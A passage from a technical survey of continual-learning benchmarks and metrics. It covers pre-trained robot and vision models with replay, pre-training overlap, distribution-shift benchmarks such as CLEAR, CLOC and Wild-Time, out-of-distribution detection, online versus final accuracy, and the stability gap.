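Guessing would score 0.5%. The two columns come from different laboratories and slightly different versions of the transformer, but neither difference could plausibly explain why CODA-Prompt lost 71 points while class averages lost 2. The prompt methods also kept their original settings, which their designers had chosen for larger tasks, so retuning might recover some of the lost points.

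Prabhu and colleagues suspect that prompts learned on many classes capture distinctions that remain useful later, and that prompts learned on two classes don't. This explanation fits the earlier class-incremental results, since a network training on a single-class task has no classes to distinguish.

### Robot models with small replay memories

The image experiments favour methods that leave the pre-trained network unchanged, but a robot usually has to update its network to learn new movements. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, from March 2026, measures what happens when large pre-trained models keep training. It tests two vision-language-action models, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The researchers trained both on the LIBERO manipulation tasks in sequence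 and compared them with three small policies whose vision and control parts started from random weights.

All five used experience replay with a memory of 10, 100 or 1,000 recorded steps for each earlier task (about 0.2%, 2% or 20% of a task's data). Forgetting here is the average drop in a task's success rate from when the model learns it to later points in the stream. The table averages forgetting over three of LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

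| Model | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0 (pre-trained) | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| GR00T N1.5 (pre-trained) | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Small diffusion policy | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Small transformer policy | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Small vision-transformer policy | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

With 100 steps, the pre-trained models forgot a quarter to a half as much as the small ones. With 10 steps, nearly every model forgot, and two of the small policies lost less than GR00T did. GR00T started from a success rate of 0.94, so it could drop further.

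Replay protected the models from forgetting. On one group of tasks, Pi0's forgetting score was 0.70 when it trained on each task in turn with no memory, 0.61 with EWC, and 0 when it replayed 1,000 stored steps. GR00T showed the same pattern. The phrase "resistant to forgetting" in the paper's title therefore holds only for models that also use replay.

The small policies have 15 to 26 million parameters and the large ones about 3 billion, so this comparison mixes pre-training with size. A better one trains Pi0 itself from three starting points, with 1,000 stored steps:

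| Starting point of Pi0 | Success rate | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Images, text and robot data | 0.863 | −0.03 |
| Images and text only | 0.899 | 0.02 |
| Random weights | 0.655 | −0.04 |

None of the three versions forgot. The from-scratch model learned the tasks less well, yet it would have ranked first on forgetting alone. Its size explains part of its low forgetting, since among from-scratch versions of Pi0, forgetting fell from 0.11 for the smallest to −0.05 for the largest. Pre-training mattered more to forgetting when the memory was small. With a memory of 10 steps, all three versions forgot, but the one pre-trained on robot data kept part of its success on some tasks.

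After training on one more task, Pi0 also regained its best performance on the previous one in 6% to 11% of the original training steps, while the small transformer policy needed 33% to 187%. Pi0's quick recovery is the "faster remembering" that He and colleagues proposed as a goal, though it used the task's full original data.

### Two readings of low forgetting

These results could mean that pre-training largely solves the problem, because broad features serve most new tasks, the model needs to change little, and a small memory handles what remains. They could also mean that the test tasks are too similar to the pre-training data, so the tests mostly measure what the model learned in pre-training.

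Pre-training data may overlap with a benchmark by containing the test images themselves, other photographs of the same classes, or only similar kinds of pictures. Lee and colleagues included Mini-ImageNet as an extreme case because its 100 classes come from the ImageNet collection that their network had already learned to label. Pre-training raised iCaRL's score by 61 points on Mini-ImageNet, compared with 42 on CIFAR-100 and 38 on CUB-200. Zhou and colleagues call it meaningless to test models pre-trained on ImageNet-21k with ImageNet, so they added ImageNet-A, ObjectNet, OmniBenchmark and VTAB. Janson and colleagues also ask for benchmarks that differ from the pre-training data. OSAKA, which a later section covers, starts from a pre-trained model and then deliberately adds tasks that differ from its pre-training data.

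A researcher with access to the pre-training data can compare the lists of classes and search for near-copies of the test images. Without access, the model's own score is the best clue. If a simple classifier on frozen features comes close to joint training, the benchmark leaves little room for any continual-learning method to show its worth. Prabhu and colleagues report both scores for seven datasets, with the transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k:

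| Dataset | Frozen features | Joint training | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 2.6 |
| VTAB | 92.4 | 95.5 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.8 | 93.8 | 7.0 |
| OmniBenchmark | 75.3 | 83.8 | 8.5 |
| Stanford Cars | 67.1 | 86.9 | 19.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 64.9 | 86.6 | 21.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 42.2 | 70.8 | 28.6 |

VTAB and OmniBenchmark were chosen for being unlike ImageNet, yet their gaps are only 3 and 9 points. Either these datasets are not different enough from ImageNet, or the features do carry over to unfamiliar images, which would support the first reading. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A contain object types that ImageNet also covers, but their gaps exceed 20 points, so shared class names don't guarantee an easy test.

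Separating the two readings requires removing the suspect material from the pre-training data and training again, which is expensive. The robot study comes close to doing this. The version of Pi0 that had never seen robot data learned the LIBERO tasks as well as the version that had, and with 1,000 stored steps it forgot almost nothing. Overlap with earlier robot recordings can't explain that result. But with only 10 stored steps, pre-training on robot data did help.

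### When the tasks are too much like each other

A benchmark can also be too easy because its tasks resemble one another. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) found this in *CL-VISTA* when they tested video models that answer questions about short clips. Earlier work had split a single dataset, NExT-QA or STAR, into tasks by question type. Guo and colleagues trained a pre-trained model, Video-LLaVA, on these tasks in sequence with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Without any protection against forgetting, the model did nearly as well as one trained on all the tasks together.

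On STAR, Video-LLaVA scored 37.5% before any training and 89.4% after training on STAR alone, so prior knowledge of the answers can't be the reason. What the model learned for one type of question also helped with the next.

They propose two checks for such redundancy. One passes every video and question through a separate embedding model, averages the vectors for each task and measures the distance between the averages. The other examines the training loss at the start of the second task. On the old benchmarks, this loss was about the same as at the end of the first task and far below the starting loss of a model trained on the second task alone, so the model was in effect still training on the first task.

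CL-VISTA replaces these sequences with eight tasks from different sources, in this order: counting, spatial layout, traffic, films, computer interfaces, science, sports and reasoning. The distances between tasks are much larger, and the loss at the start of the second task is higher than for a model that trains only on that task. Guo and colleagues also removed science and sports questions that a language model could answer without the video.

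Forgetting returned in unprotected LoRA training, where the average task score fell from 78.4% just after learning each task to 68.6% at the end of the stream. Six of the ten continual-learning methods finished below this baseline, including both regularization methods (OLoRA and RegLoRA). The best two, MR-LoRA (79.0%) and DISCO (77.4%), keep a separate set of added matrices for each task and choose among them at test time. Joint training on all tasks scored 77.9%.

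The ranking of the methods changed again when Guo and colleagues tested the finished models on five general video benchmarks that share no data with the training tasks.

| Method | Eight CL-VISTA tasks | General video benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| MR-LoRA | 78.95 | 38.96 |
| DISCO | 77.37 | 37.92 |
| SMoLoRA | 72.09 | 43.96 |
| Replay | 70.95 | 44.67 |
| *Unprotected LoRA* | 68.64 | 43.90 |

Kendall's tau between the two columns is 0.38 across the ten methods and the unprotected baseline. MR-LoRA fell from first place to sixth and DISCO from second to eighth, while plain replay with 100 stored examples per task moved up to first. Guo and colleagues conclude that keeping tasks apart preserves each skill but stops the model from combining skills on unfamiliar videos.

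More than half of MR-LoRA's deficit on the five general benchmarks comes from NExT-QA, where it trailed unprotected LoRA by 16 points. On the other four it trailed by about 2 points on average. The stream ends with the STAR reasoning task, and recent training on similar questions may help a model on NExT-QA. Guo and colleagues used a single task order, so the experiment can't separate an effect of task order from a general weakness of MR-LoRA.

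## When the data shift away from what was seen before

A pre-trained model has an advantage on a stream that resembles its pre-training data. A stream can also shift away from its own earlier data, and most split benchmarks include only one narrow form of this shift.

### Kinds of shift

If $x$ is an input and $y$ its correct answer, the data follow a distribution $P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$. Either factor can change, and new answers can appear.

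When only $P(x)$ changes, the inputs look unfamiliar but the right answers stay the same. For example, a road should still be labeled a road in bad weather. *CLoRA* (2025), a paper on labeling the parts of street scenes, combines this shift with new classes. It starts with ordinary city photographs and then adds classes using photographs taken in adverse conditions.

When $P(y \mid x)$ changes, the same input needs a different answer. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from classifying research preprints by subject from their titles. The phrase "neural network attack" used to indicate computer security but later became more common in machine learning. A model that perfectly remembers the old category gets such titles wrong, so some forgetting helps.

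New classes are the shift that split benchmarks such as Split CIFAR-100 contain.

Any of these changes can be sudden or gradual. Portraits in American high-school yearbooks changed slowly with fashion between 1930 and 2013. Yao and colleagues wanted only gradual shifts, so they left out a dataset on how strongly drugs bind to their targets, on which performance dropped abruptly in 2017. On data from 2017 to 2020, the predictions of a model trained on the preceding four years had a correlation of only 0.36 with the measurements, compared with 0.72 for a model trained on all the years.

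### What split benchmarks leave out

All the tasks in a split benchmark come from one dataset, so the source and style of the images stay the same. Faber, Zurek and colleagues argue in *From MNIST to ImageNet and back* (2024) that this similarity makes forgetting easier to prevent and the scores too optimistic.

*Out-of-distribution forgetting* (2023) describes the standard setup, in which each task's test data follow the same distribution as its training data. But a deployed model always works on data that arrive after its training, and these may follow a different distribution.

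Split benchmarks may be too hard in one respect. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *The CLEAR Benchmark*, point out that the real world tends to change smoothly, while split benchmarks jump from one set of classes to another. After such a jump, knowledge from earlier tasks helps little with later ones.

### CLEAR: testing on the next period

Lin and colleagues built CLEAR from photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014. They sorted 7.8 million of them by date and split them into eleven equal periods. For each of the last ten periods, they collected 3,300 labeled images: 300 for each of ten classes whose appearance changes over time, such as computers, cameras and cosplay, and 300 background images. The set of classes stays the same in every period, so CLEAR is a domain-incremental benchmark.

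The usual protocol trains on 70% of a period's images and tests on the other 30%. Lin and colleagues also tested each model on images from the next period. Their own *streaming* protocol trains on all of one period's images and tests on all of the next period's, which then become training data. The table shows accuracy in percent for a network trained from scratch, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Trained on 70%, same period | Trained on 70%, next period | Trained on 100%, next period |
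|---|---|---|---|
| LwF | 77.8 | 75.7 | 78.8 |
| Experience replay | 77.3 | 75.6 | 78.1 |
| EWC | 76.6 | 74.3 | 77.1 |
| A-GEM | 76.2 | 73.6 | 77.4 |
| SI | 76.0 | 73.6 | 76.9 |
| Memory only, recent images favoured | 75.5 | 72.7 | 77.2 |
| CWR | 69.5 | 67.8 | 71.1 |
| Memory only, random sample | 69.5 | 67.7 | 71.6 |
| GDumb | 66.0 | 64.3 | 67.4 |

The two "memory only" methods train only on the stored images, and CWR protects old knowledge through the network's structure.

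With the same training images, every method scored 1.7 to 2.8 points lower on the next period than on the period it was trained on, but none of the 36 pairs of methods changed order. Scores in the last column are higher than in the first only because the model trained on 43% more images. A few methods swap places in the last column, but the gaps between them are 0.3 points or less, which is within the noise.

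The gap also shrinks with pre-training. Lin and colleagues trained a network without labels on 700,000 images from the earliest period, froze it and trained only a linear layer on top. LwF's next-period accuracy rose from 75.7% to 90.7%, and the gap between same-period and next-period accuracy narrowed to between 0.5 and 1.2 points for all methods. The shift is easier to see over longer stretches, where a model of this kind scored 90% on the first labeled period but only 82% on the tenth.

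GDumb came last in every column. In Lee and colleagues' earlier experiment on Split CIFAR-100, it had outscored both experience replay and LwF. Lin and colleagues suggest that when the data change smoothly, GDumb wastes useful knowledge by retraining from scratch. In further tests, they found that continuing to train an existing network always beat starting again in each period. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, including how often the learner sees each image, so smoothness may not explain the whole reversal.

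The choice of stored images mattered more than most choices of method. A memory that favours recent images beat a random sample of the stream by 5 points on the next period. It even raised average accuracy on earlier periods, from 70.0% to 75.8%.

### CLOC: a long stream of dated photographs

CLOC, released in 2021, contains 39 million photographs from the same Flickr collection, with dates and locations, and the model has to predict the location. Each small batch is used first for testing and then for training, so the main score is cumulative online accuracy. A separate test on older photographs measures what the model has retained.

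*Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (Ghunaim et al., 2023) tested leading continual-learning methods on CLOC with a stream that continues while slow methods are still training. A simple baseline beat them all. The test combined CLOC's natural shift with a time limit, so the shift alone can't explain the result. The score is also open to question, because *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (Hammoud et al., 2023) found that even a classifier that ignores the images can reach high online accuracy by exploiting patterns in the order of the labels.

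Both benchmarks remain in use. *DuoCL* (2026), which introduces a new replay-era competitor to the methods above, still reports results on CLEAR and CLOC.

### Wild-Time: training on the past, testing on the future

Yao and colleagues collected five datasets with real dates and defined six prediction tasks on them. In their main test, they train on everything before a cut-off date and test on everything after it. For example, the yearbook models train on portraits from before 1970 and predict the gender of students in later ones.

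They compared four continual learners, trained on the past data in chronological order, with a reference model trained jointly on all of the same data in the ordinary way. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, except in the mortality row, which shows the area under the ROC curve.

| Task | Joint, same period | Joint, future | Naive fine-tuning, future | EWC, future | SI, future | A-GEM, future |
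|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 82.0 | 80.1 | 78.7 | 81.0 |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 44.3 | 44.0 | 44.3 | 44.1 |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 62.2 | 66.4 | 62.6 | 64.0 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 63.4 | 62.1 | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| News category from headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 69.6 | 69.4 | 70.5 | 70.2 |
| Preprint category from title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 |

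Joint training scored lower on later examples in all six tasks, by 11.5 points on average. To check whether the later examples are harder, Yao and colleagues trained another model on data from all periods and tested it on the same examples. The score for predicting deaths in hospital rose from 72.9 to 91.0, and accuracy on preprint titles rose from 45.9% to 52.1%. Shift therefore explains much of the drop on these tasks. For readmission, however, training on all periods lowered accuracy from 61.3% to 57.2%, a result they don't discuss. Harder examples or noise may account for the drop on that task.

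Whether continual learning beat joint training depended on the task. All four continual learners beat joint training by more than 4 points on preprint titles, but trailed it by about 10 points on satellite images and on deaths in hospital. Naive fine-tuning beat joint training on preprint titles with all three language models that Yao and colleagues tried, and lost to it on satellite images with all three image networks.

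Naive fine-tuning can beat joint training, which is usually the upper reference. Yao and colleagues attribute the gain to sequential training's bias towards the most recent data. This bias helps if the near future resembles the recent past more than it resembles the whole archive, but hurts if sequential training has overwritten what the model learned from older examples that are still useful.

Methods that protect against forgetting improved little on naive fine-tuning. EWC, SI and A-GEM all stayed within 2 points of it on four of the six tasks, and SI trailed it by 3.3 points on yearbook portraits. The test never returns to old data, so remembering old data raises a method's score only if it helps on later data. EWC's 4-point lead on readmission is the largest, but accuracy on that task varied by several points between runs.

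The amount of training data can also reverse the ranking. On yearbook portraits, naive fine-tuning beat joint training by 2.5 points when both were trained on 90% of each period's data. With 30%, joint training still reached 77% accuracy, while naive fine-tuning fell to 52%, about chance with two labels.

Yao and colleagues also tested methods designed for distribution shift, and none of the thirteen approaches was consistently more robust than ordinary training.

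### Six datasets in two orders

Faber and colleagues built a stream with larger shifts between tasks by drawing each task from a different image dataset. The tasks run from easy to hard: handwritten digits (MNIST), characters from an invented alphabet, clothing, house numbers, small photographs (CIFAR-10) and more varied photographs (TinyImageNet). A second stream reverses the order. Every task has ten classes with 500 training images each, so random guessing within any task scores 10%.

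The table shows results for the smallest network when the model is not told which task it is given. Each score is the accuracy on all tasks seen so far, averaged over every stage of training. Each learner's rank out of eleven is in brackets.

| Method | Easy to hard | Hard to easy |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0.755 (1) | 0.550 (1) |
| GEM | 0.572 (2) | 0.297 (3) |
| Generative replay | 0.558 (3) | 0.351 (2) |
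| CWRStar | 0.324 (4) | 0.079 (11) |
| GDumb | 0.304 (5) | 0.155 (10) |
| LwF | 0.222 (6) | 0.216 (5) |
| EWC | 0.220 (7) | 0.190 (8) |
| MAS | 0.215 (8) | 0.223 (4) |
| Naive fine-tuning | 0.213 (9) | 0.199 (7) |
| SI | 0.206 (10) | 0.205 (6) |
| A-GEM | 0.188 (11) | 0.175 (9) |
| *Joint training* | 0.868 | 0.735 |

Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.31. Of the 19 pairs of methods that swap order, 13 involve CWRStar or GDumb, which fell from the middle of the table to the bottom. The six methods from LwF to A-GEM score so closely that their order means little, especially since Faber and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs.

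CWRStar's fall depends partly on how the score is calculated. The method freezes most of the network, and Faber and colleagues observe that it seems mainly to memorize the first task, which is MNIST in the easy-to-hard stream. The average counts the first task at all six stages and the last task only once, so a method that remembers only MNIST still scores fairly well. This weighting also favours the easy-to-hard stream in general, which makes the drop in scores between the columns hard to interpret.

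GEM's reversal is harder to dismiss. When Faber and colleagues gave the model the task identity, GEM scored 0.613 in the easy-to-hard stream and 0.269 in the reverse order, going from well ahead of naive fine-tuning to well behind it.

Replay, with a memory of only 200 images, beat all the other continual learners in 11 of the 12 combinations of network, task order and scenario, and lost narrowly to generative replay in the other. These experiments show that the order of very different tasks can change the ranking of the methods below replay. They include no single-dataset stream under the same conditions, so they can't show whether mixing datasets changes the ranking.

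### One class at a time in 3D scenes

Kontogianni, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested a different kind of data, 3D scans, in *Is Continual Learning Ready for Real-world Challenges?* Their models assign a class, such as wall or chair, to every point in a scan. Earlier tests on indoor scans typically trained a model on 15, 17 or 19 of 20 classes together and then added the rest.

Kontogianni and colleagues instead start from random weights, introduce one class per task, and pass over each task's data once. Objects from future classes remain visible in the scans but are unlabeled, as they would be for a robot that has not yet learned those classes. Some classes appear in only a few scenes, so they reuse those scenes to give every class about the same number of scenes.

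With up to five tasks, all the methods performed about equally well. After a few more, most scores fell almost to zero, including those of LwF, MAS and newer methods that use language models or transformers. Only experience replay stayed competitive. On the 20 classes of ScanNet, a dataset of indoor scans, it needed a third of the dataset in memory to score 42.1%, while joint training scored 66.4%. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes.

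The longer sequence separated methods that had looked equal on short sequences, so it did not reverse a clear ranking. The new protocol changes the number of tasks, the number of passes and the starting weights all at once, so we can't tell which one caused the collapse.

An easier protocol gave more favorable results on related data. *Continual Learning for LiDAR Semantic Segmentation* (2023) tested class-incremental methods on SemanticKITTI, a set of outdoor laser scans that Kontogianni and colleagues also use, and reported results in line with those of ordinary offline training.

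### Learning new classes and recognizing unfamiliar ones

A deployed model also receives inputs from classes it has not yet learned. An *out-of-distribution detector* scores how unfamiliar each input looks and flags those whose scores cross a threshold. Researchers usually develop detectors for models that no longer change.

Continual learning breaks that assumption. One common detector stores the average feature vector of each class and measures how far a new input lies from the nearest average. Replay and regularization methods protect a model's accuracy on old classes but still let its features change. If the stored averages aren't updated, images from old classes can end up far from them, and the detector can mistake those images for new classes. Detectors that use only the model's outputs, such as its highest predicted probability, have no stored averages to go out of date.

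Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, tested more than 450 combinations of continual-learning methods and detectors on Split CIFAR-100. After each task, the classes learned so far counted as familiar and those in later tasks as unfamiliar. Simple detectors based on the model's outputs were the most reliable. The distance-based detector was usually among the worst, but it did better with iCaRL, which classifies images by comparing them with class averages, than with joint training.

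Combining the best method with the best detector did not give the best results. The table shows results for six methods on ten tasks, averaged over three class orders. Accuracy is average incremental accuracy, and detection is the area under the ROC curve, using the highest predicted probability. Both are in percent. BiC is a replay method that corrects the model's bias towards recent classes, and DynamicER adds new network parts for each task. The last two columns show results with *outlier exposure*, which trains the model to make low-confidence predictions on a separate set of unrelated images.

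| Method | Accuracy | Detection | Accuracy with outlier exposure | Detection with outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiC | 62.0 | 64.7 | 55.9 | 72.1 |
| DynamicER | 59.6 | 58.3 | 66.5 | 60.8 |
| iCaRL | 57.7 | 62.8 | 24.9 | 55.2 |
| ER-ACE | 57.2 | 65.5 | 50.7 | 66.1 |
| Replay | 54.4 | 64.8 | 54.1 | 71.7 |
| LwF | 45.6 | 61.3 | 26.3 | 59.4 |
| *Joint training* | 76.3 | 74.5 | 72.6 | 76.9 |

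Kendall's tau between the first two columns is −0.07 for the six continual learners, so accuracy barely predicts which of them best detects unfamiliar classes. DynamicER ranked second in accuracy but last in detection, behind LwF, whose accuracy was 14 points lower. The correlation is stronger across all fifteen methods because some, such as EWC and SI, did badly at both.

Outlier exposure also changed the accuracy ranking. BiC led without it, but DynamicER led by more than 10 points with it. iCaRL lost 33 points and LwF 19. Both rely on distillation, so training a model to be unsure about outliers may conflict with training it to reproduce the old model's outputs, though Gupta and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

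The benchmark's unfamiliar classes also come from CIFAR-100, so the benchmark does not test the detectors on images from a different source. The results cover new classes but not the changes over time that CLEAR and Wild-Time measure.

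## What the score measures and when it is taken

The choice of score can change which method ranks best, even when the models and the training stream are the same. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning* (Soutif-Cormerais, Cossu and colleagues, 2023) compared replay methods on Split CIFAR-100 with 20 tasks. Images arrived ten at a time, and the learner could revisit old ones only through a memory of 2,000 images. The table shows four accuracy measures in percent, averaged over five runs.

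| Method | Final | Any-time | Worst-case | Probed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay + LwF | 30.4 | 39.2 | 15.3 | 44.4 |
| ER-ACE | 29.9 | 38.5 | 14.9 | 42.4 |
| MIR | 29.4 | 33.1 | 11.6 | 43.4 |
| DER++ | 29.3 | 37.5 | 13.4 | 44.0 |
| SCR | 28.3 | 42.1 | 20.3 | 37.0 |
| Experience replay | 28.2 | 36.6 | 12.5 | 44.9 |
| RAR | 28.2 | 38.2 | 14.9 | 42.3 |

Any-time accuracy is the average of tests run after every batch on all the tasks seen so far. Worst-case accuracy combines the accuracy on the newest task with the lowest accuracy recorded on each earlier task. Probed accuracy measures how good the trained network's features are. To compute it, researchers freeze the network and fit a new output layer to all the training data. RAR is a replay method that alters stored images to make them harder to classify.

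Replay with LwF ranked first on final accuracy, SCR on the next two measures, and plain replay on the last. Kendall's tau between the any-time and probed rankings is −0.33 for these seven methods. An eighth method, A-GEM, scored far below the others on every measure, and including it raises tau to 0.

The final scores are too close to name a winner, but SCR's 5-point lead on worst-case accuracy is well outside the noise. Part of that lead may come from SCR's larger replay batches, which contain 118 stored images per update instead of 10. In a run with a memory of 8,000 images, plain replay caught up with SCR on final accuracy when it used batches of the same size. On Split TinyImageNet, SCR did worse than plain replay on all four measures.

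### Accuracy along the way and accuracy at the end

Final average accuracy tests only the last version of the model. *Cumulative online accuracy*, the main score on CLOC, tests every version on whatever comes next. Over $N$ batches, it is

$$A_{\text{online}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} a_t$$

where $a_t$ is the accuracy on batch $t$ of a model that has trained only on the batches before it. Any-time accuracy, which i-Blurry uses, also tests the model throughout the stream, but on held-out examples of tasks it has already met. It therefore doesn't measure how well the model handles incoming data.

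In an invented example, a stream presents tasks A, B and C for ten batches each. Learner Quick gets 20% of each task's first batch right and 90% of every later batch, but forgets fast. Learner Steady also starts each task at 20%, gains 10 points per batch and levels off at 70%, but forgets almost nothing.

| Score (%) | Quick | Steady |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative online accuracy | 83 | 55 |
| Task A after the whole stream | 20 | 66 |
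| Task B after the whole stream | 40 | 68 |
| Task C after the whole stream | 90 | 70 |
| Final average accuracy | 50 | 68 |

Quick wins by 28 points on online accuracy and loses by 18 on final average accuracy.

The online ranking also depends on how often the stream switches tasks. Suppose the stream cycles through the three tasks in visits of $n$ batches. Steady stays at about 68%. Quick starts every visit at 20% again and averages $90 - 70/n$ percent, so it leads when visits last four batches (72.5%) or more and trails when they last three (66.7%) or fewer. *Online Fast Adaptation and Knowledge Accumulation* (2020), which introduced OSAKA, points out that online accuracy can reflect good retention because a more stable model recovers old performance sooner. This applies only to tasks that return during the test.

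### When neighbouring examples share a label

Hammoud and colleagues challenged online accuracy with a predictor that ignores the image and outputs the most common label among the last few examples. They tested it on CLOC and on CGLM, a stream of 460,000 dated photographs of 10,788 landmarks. On CGLM it scored 50% by repeating the previous label, against 0.01% for a random baseline. On CLOC it scored 17%, against 2% for the random baseline. People probably upload several photographs of the same place together, so the last label is a good guess for the next.

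OverAdapt was built to test whether a trained network would exploit the same pattern. It freezes a pre-trained network and trains only the output layer, always on the most recent examples. On CGLM it beat the best earlier method by more than 30 points. The table compares it with two variants that train the whole network. Retention is the final model's accuracy on held-out images from the entire stream, and all scores are in percent.

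| Training | CGLM online | CGLM retention | CLOC online | CLOC retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer, latest examples (OverAdapt) | 82 | 5 | 27 | 1 |
| Whole network, latest examples | 78 | 7 | 24 | 1 |
| Whole network, random past examples | 34 | 42 | 14 | 18 |

The last two rows differ only in which examples the network trains on, and that difference reverses their ranking. On both datasets, the row with higher online accuracy has lower retention.

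Hammoud and colleagues propose *near-future accuracy* instead. After training on example $t$, the model predicts example $t + 1 + S$ rather than $t + 1$. They set the gap $S$ to the smallest value at which the image-blind predictor does no better than chance, which is 256 examples on CGLM and 16,384 on CLOC. A larger gap would also remove the correlation, but the test data might then have drifted away from what the model had just learned.

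On CGLM, the networks trained on the latest examples lost about 70 points under the new measure, while those trained on random past examples scored about the same as before. Random sampling therefore went from losing to winning by a wide margin. OverAdapt fell to roughly 12%, while ACM, an earlier method it had beaten by more than 30 points, scored 29%. ACM uses frozen features to look up the most similar stored images.

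The ranking reversed less completely on CLOC. Random sampling also overtook training on the latest examples, but a mixture of the two had the highest online and near-future accuracy. The mixture retained much less than random sampling did.

Hammoud and colleagues acknowledge that the new measure removes correlations between labels but not between images, and that they can't show conclusively that it measures fast adaptation. It is also debatable whether the label correlation is a flaw. If a deployed system received the correct label for each photograph before the next one arrived, repeating the last label would be a sensible strategy. In most applications, though, labels arrive late or not at all, so high online accuracy overstates how well the system would perform.

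Published CLOC scores also come from different tests. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) notes that the first results used a stream filtered to remove some short-term correlations, while later papers report accuracy on the unfiltered stream.

### The stability gap

Scores taken at the end of each task don't show how accuracy changes during training. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested models after every training step. They found that accuracy on old tasks drops sharply just after the switch to a new task and then partly recovers. They call this the *stability gap*.

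Experience replay reached a final average accuracy of 32.9% on Split Mini-ImageNet, which has 20 tasks of five classes each. De Lange and colleagues also recorded the lowest accuracy that each earlier task reached at any step after the model had learned it. These minimums averaged 0.5%, so accuracy on nearly every earlier task had dropped almost to zero at some point.

Testing the model less often reveals less of the drop in accuracy. On Split MNIST, where each task lasted about 500 steps, the average minimum accuracy was 73.0% with a test after every step, 77.4% with a test every 10 steps and 91.3% with a test every 100. Chance can lower a minimum taken over thousands of tests, but the effect was small here. The average minimum was 72.3% with the full test sets and 73.0% with 1,000 images per task.

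The gap grows when tasks differ more. De Lange and colleagues trained replay on three versions of MNIST, each rotated further than the last. When they raised the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees, final average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, while average minimum accuracy fell by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%.

They explain the drop by splitting the gradient into a part that learns the new task and a part that protects the old ones:

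$$\nabla L = \alpha \, \nabla L_{\text{new}} + (1 - \alpha) \, \nabla L_{\text{old}}$$

Just before a switch, the model has already learned the old tasks, so the loss on stored examples is near its minimum and $\nabla L_{\text{old}}$ is close to zero. The first updates after the switch therefore follow the new task's gradient almost entirely. They damage performance on the old tasks and raise the loss on the stored examples. The replay gradient then grows and starts to reverse the damage, so replay protects old tasks partly by relearning them.

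The same thing happens with penalties. EWC's penalty is zero at the switch because no weight has moved yet, and LwF's is zero because the model and its saved copy are still identical. De Lange and colleagues observed the gap in EWC, SI and LwF. GEM's gap is harder to explain. GEM checks the direction of the old tasks' gradients and ignores their size, so it might have avoided the problem, yet its gap on Split MNIST was larger than replay's.

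A bigger replay memory doesn't remove the gap, which persisted on Split MNIST even when the memory held every past example. Methods that give each task its own frozen weights can't have this gap, so scores that count the drops in accuracy will tend to favour them over replay.

Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern in agents that learn from rewards. The three tasks shared the same physics and goal (either balancing a pole on a cart or a similar pendulum problem), but each transformed the agent's readings differently. The agents kept training on every task met so far, in equal proportion. Even so, with all four algorithms, performance on earlier tasks dropped sharply after at least one switch, then recovered partly or fully. The result held over 50 seeds.

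Pusch and colleagues also tested networks whose weights lay on a straight line between those saved at the end of successive tasks. For two of the four algorithms, performance on the first task stayed high all along the line, although it had dropped during training. So there were good solutions between the old and new weights, but the optimizer passed through worse ones. The usual end-of-task scores would not have shown this.

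Researchers disagree about whether a temporary drop does lasting harm. *STABLE* (2026) suggests that much of final forgetting may happen shortly after a switch. It introduces an optimizer that pulls the weights back towards earlier values more strongly at that point, and reports much better retention than with the standard Adam optimizer. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues found that methods with deep drops could still end up with good features. Plain replay had the best probed accuracy in the table above but one of the lowest worst-case scores. A method with a serious stability gap could therefore still recover well enough to lead on final accuracy.

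### Finer measures of forgetting

Testing more often changes when researchers take the score. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 change what it records.

Accuracy can't distinguish a class the model has nearly retained from one it has lost completely. *The Gentle Collapse* (Anwar, Wagner et al., 2026) gives an example with four classes. Model A gives the correct class a probability of 0.48 and a wrong one 0.49. Model B gives the correct class 0.05 and a wrong one 0.70. Both predictions are wrong, so both have zero accuracy. The paper's *confusion margin* adds 1 to the probability of the correct class and subtracts the highest probability given to any class, which gives 0.99 for A and 0.35 for B.

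They proposed six such measures and tested them on replay with Split CIFAR-100. Among classes whose accuracy had dropped to zero, the middle half of the confusion margins ran from 0.32 to 0.50. The learner also used the measures to choose which classes to replay. When it chose by the trend over the last three passes through the data, final accuracy was 41.1% using one of the new measures and 34.8% using the trend in accuracy. Ordinary training loss also gave 41.1%, so the benefit comes from using a graded signal and doesn't require a new measure.

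Forgetting scores can also make a learner look good when it has little to forget, as they did for EWC++ trained from scratch. *MANGO* (2026) reports backward transfer on Split CIFAR-100 with each example seen once. Naive fine-tuning scored −31.3 points and experience replay −46.9, so replay was worse than no protection by this measure. The paper instead compares methods on final, any-time and worst-case accuracy. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) measures forgetting relative to earlier accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as a 25% loss and a fall from 40% to 20% as a 50% loss, although both are 20 points.

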